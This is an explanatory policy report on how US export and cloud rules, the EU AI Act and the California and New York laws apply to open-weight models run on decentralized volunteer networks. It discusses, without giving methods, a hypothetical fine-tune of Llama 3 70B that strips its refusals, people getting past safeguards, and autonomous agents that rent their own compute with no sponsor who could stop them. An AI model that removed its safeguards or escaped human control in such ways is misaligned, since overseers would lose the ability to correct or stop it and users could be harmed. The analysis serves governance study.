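In early December 2026, US law had no general duty for cloud providers to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 for American cloud companies with foreign customers. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* explains that a provider or its foreign reseller would have needed good reason to believe it knew the true identity of each customer and each beneficial owner (the people who ultimately own the customer). It would also have had to collect payment details and the network addresses that customers used. AGORA, a database of AI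 laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule | Proposed in January 2024, not final | Would require checks on foreign cloud customers |
| Remote access rule | In force since November 19, 2026 | Requires export licenses for chips in data centers that serve certain foreign companies on a large scale |
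| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026, awaiting a Senate vote in July | Would let the government control remote access to chips and other items |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily |

The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, is renewing a call for the government to make customer screening mandatory. Smith also wants cloud companies to report questionable behavior, and presents the checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models. By contrast, IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes reporting under the Cloud Security Act as voluntary.

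The remote access rule comes closest to a working identity check, but it is based on the location of a customer's parent company rather than the customer's activities. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out cloud computing is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The rule is intended to close this gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

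*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provided this much have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits.

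An H100 card scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 cards. The rule may slow a company that wants to train a large model, but someone who wants a private copy of Llama 3 70B to write phishing emails can run it on two cards, less than 1% of the limit.

The rule also adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads over a network. That sounds like Parallax, but a room in someone's home is not really a data center. Morrison Foerster expects the way data centers are added together to be a main subject of comments on the rule, which are open until January 19, 2027.

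The pending Remote Access Security Act could go further. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the Act would leave the Commerce Department to decide which items and customers to cover. According to IAPS, the Senate text covers only rented infrastructure, while the House text seems to include software services and so might cover access to the models themselves.

Customer checks designed for training fit inference poorly. Ansari points out that a training customer is usually a large company that books machines for a long job, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. A cloud company can check the gateway that rents its machines, but the gateway would have to check its own customers, and a 50-request free plan provides little revenue to fund those checks.

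### Who must do what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law as amended in July. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

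The law treats a model and a system separately. Llama 3 is a general-purpose model, and a health app built on it is a system.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
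| Provider of a system | Mark AI-generated content, tell people they are dealing with an AI |
| Provider of a high-risk system, such as one for hiring | Also meet detailed safety requirements and report serious incidents |
| Deployer | Label deepfakes; with a high-risk system, follow the instructions, monitor its use and report serious incidents |
| Private user | None under this law |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Ansari notes that this threshold, like similar ones elsewhere, creates no duties for inference.

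Someone who modifies a model may become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines draw the line at one third of the computing used to train the original. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, and Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

$$6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})\approx 6.3\times10^{24}.$$

Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens takes about $4.2\times10^{18}$ calculations, or one 500,000th of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. Removing a model's refusals can take far fewer. The guidelines' threshold is based on the amount of computation, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

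The law has one exemption for open-source models and another for open-source systems. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk can skip most of the documentation, but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Open-source systems are exempt from the whole law unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have to meet its transparency rules. The Llama license probably doesn't qualify as open source under the guidelines, because companies with more than 700 million users need separate permission from Meta. Qwen models released under a standard open-source license are more likely to qualify.

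The July amendments moved several dates, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce them; transparency rules for new systems |
| December 2, 2026 | New bans on certain sexual content; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
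| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The December 2026 date is easy to miss among the postponements. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the marking duty covers text as well as pictures and sound.

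The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks them by supplying a system for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) accounts for providers losing control over models they release. A provider that keeps control of its system through a website could be expected to follow up on misuse and report it. If someone gets around a safeguard, the corrections required depend on how the provider released the system, including whether it was released as open source.

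A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a breach of duties to protect fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 in the most disruptive cases. This duty applies to almost nothing until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Providers of models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

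### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, regulate the developers of the largest models. Both laws cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

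Those developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's penalties go up to $3 million for repeat violations.

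Neither law imposes duties on someone who only hosts another developer's model. California counts a risk as catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the risk of a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose to one patient doesn't qualify.

### An altered model on a volunteer network

Suppose someone in Germany trains Llama 3 70B to stop refusing requests and uploads the modified model under a pseudonym. Four unpaid volunteers in other EU countries each host 20 of the model's 80 blocks. Another person maintains the network's software. A user in France runs the client at home, asks the model about a medicine, follows the answer and suffers serious harm.

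| Party | Likely position under the AI Act | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Answers for the original model, with until August 2027 to comply | Whether it could use copyright against people who host the copy |
| Person who altered the model | Did too little training to become a model provider | Whether uploading weights without an app counts as supplying a system |
| Software maintainer | Wrote a tool that others run | Whether combining it with other people's machines makes the maintainer a system's provider |
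| Volunteers | Exempt if their hosting is purely personal | Whether running a quarter of a model means using a system "under its authority" |
| User | Exempt as a private person | None for this user; a business that set up the client itself might be both provider and deployer |

The harm fits the definition of a serious incident, but probably nobody has to report it. The model is below the systemic-risk threshold, and it isn't high-risk because nobody supplied it as a medical system. SB 53 and RAISE don't apply because Llama 3 70B was trained with about a sixteenth of the compute at which they take effect.

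California's law would also have a gap if the model were much larger. It counts the original training and later fine-tuning together when measuring a model, so one could argue that a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The revenue threshold would still exempt the hobbyist from the heaviest duties.

Being paid could change the volunteers' legal position. Under EU law, a model is on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Friends who share a model for free may fall outside that definition, but hosts who earn tokens for each request look more like a business. The law also covers "putting into service", whose definition doesn't mention commercial activity, so it may still apply to unpaid hosts.

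The marking duty fits split inference poorly. It falls on a system's provider, but in the classic Petals design only the user's client chooses the tokens and could add a text watermark. There may therefore be no provider on whom the duty falls, and the user, the only party able to comply, is exempt. Hu and Rong similarly criticize the Act's open-source exemptions for assuming an identifiable provider and not mentioning pseudonymous developers.

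If the volunteers hosted an image model without safeguards, the December bans would apply to whoever counted as its provider, even if the model were open source. As deployers, the volunteers would probably violate the bans only if they intended to produce the forbidden images. A private user with that intent would still fall outside the AI Act but would be subject to criminal law.

The injured user could still sue under ordinary liability law, but the EU's newest product liability rules would not help much. From December 9, 2026, they treat software as a product but exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The volunteers might also claim the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely transmit other people's data. That protection requires them not to modify the data, however, and a middle host transforms the data it receives. Until a court decides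 such a case, volunteers can't be certain that either the exemption or the protection covers them.

### Can anyone stop a network that nobody owns?

Hu and Rong think that gaps like these will grow. They divide decentralized AI into six layers: the model, its training, the computing, the software that turns a model into an agent, identity, and ownership. The gaps can grow even if no layer is fully decentralized, as long as a developer under pressure can move an agent from a cloud company to a home computer or an open market for computing, and doing so keeps getting cheaper.

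Training is also spreading across many machines and operators. Hu and Rong cite a 32-billion-parameter model that a worldwide pool of machines trained by reinforcement learning, and Covenant-72B, which participants trained from scratch over the public internet. Their extreme case is an agent that earns cryptocurrency and rents its own isolated hardware. Agents in the Spore.fun project pay for their computing with their own tokens and create offspring when their market value passes a threshold. Such agents have no sponsor who could cut their budget.

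In practice, supposedly ownerless systems often have a company behind them, which weakens the part of the argument that nobody would be there to receive an order. Hu and Rong place Phala at the most decentralized end of the computing layer, but when an attacker changed customers' machines in June, Phala the company reversed the changes. Hu and Rong's own remedy, building rules into the protocols, also relies on people who can receive instructions, because it requires persuading or compelling whoever writes the protocols.

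The other part is that an order would have no effect on the running system, as with Tornado Cash. That comparison flatters AI networks. Tornado Cash is a small program that thousands of Ethereum machines each store in full, while a large split model stops if a single stage has no host. Suppose four stages have three hosts each, and each host is online 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole model is then available

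$$(1-0.2^3)^4\approx 97\%$$

of the time. If legal pressure or boredom leaves one host per stage, availability falls to $0.8^4\approx 41\%$. Nobody has switched the network off, but few people would rely on it.

Closing the network is effective only while the model needs many machines. Once the model fits on one, users can run it at home. The claim that a model "cannot be stopped" is therefore close to true for small open-weight models, but this is because people can download them rather than because of the network.

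### Does spreading control lower the risk?

The position paper *Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues, by contrast, that the risk from the most advanced AI is reduced when independent participants train a model together and each machine holds only part of it. The "No-Off Problem" is the worry that no one party could halt such a model. The paper bases its analysis on new forms of governance and on a scale that might exceed what any single company can reach.

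Spreading control across operators protects users against a bad owner. A company that runs a whole model can secretly change the model's instructions, raise its price or hand its logs to a government. In a network with working integrity checks, a dishonest host has a good chance of being caught, and users can switch to another.

Each extra host for a stage weakens protection against a bad user, because blocking that user would require every host of the stage to refuse. Privacy also gets worse as a request passes through more operators. If each operator independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, a request that passes through four of them meets at least one dishonest operator about 19% of the time.

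Another possible advantage is that nobody can steal or misuse a model without having all its parts. This doesn't apply to Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. Whether it protects a model that exists only in pieces depends on how the protocol assigns layers. If hosts can choose which layers to serve, as in Petals, a single operator could serve each quarter of an 80-layer model in turn and keep the weights. To prevent this, the network would have to assign the layers itself and stop one person from registering as four hosts.

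Scale is an odd argument for safety, because a network that gathered more computing power than any company has could train a more capable model, which could do more harm if its safeguards failed.

The remaining option is governance, in which the participants decide together what the model may do. Hu and Rong report familiar problems in organizations that vote with tokens: the wealthy hold most of the votes, turnout is low, and people without tokens have no say even in decisions that affect them. Voting can also be too slow. Anthropic could shut off two models because only one company had to decide. An attacker who has found a way past a safeguard needs only a night, but a network that has to vote on changing the safeguard might take a week.
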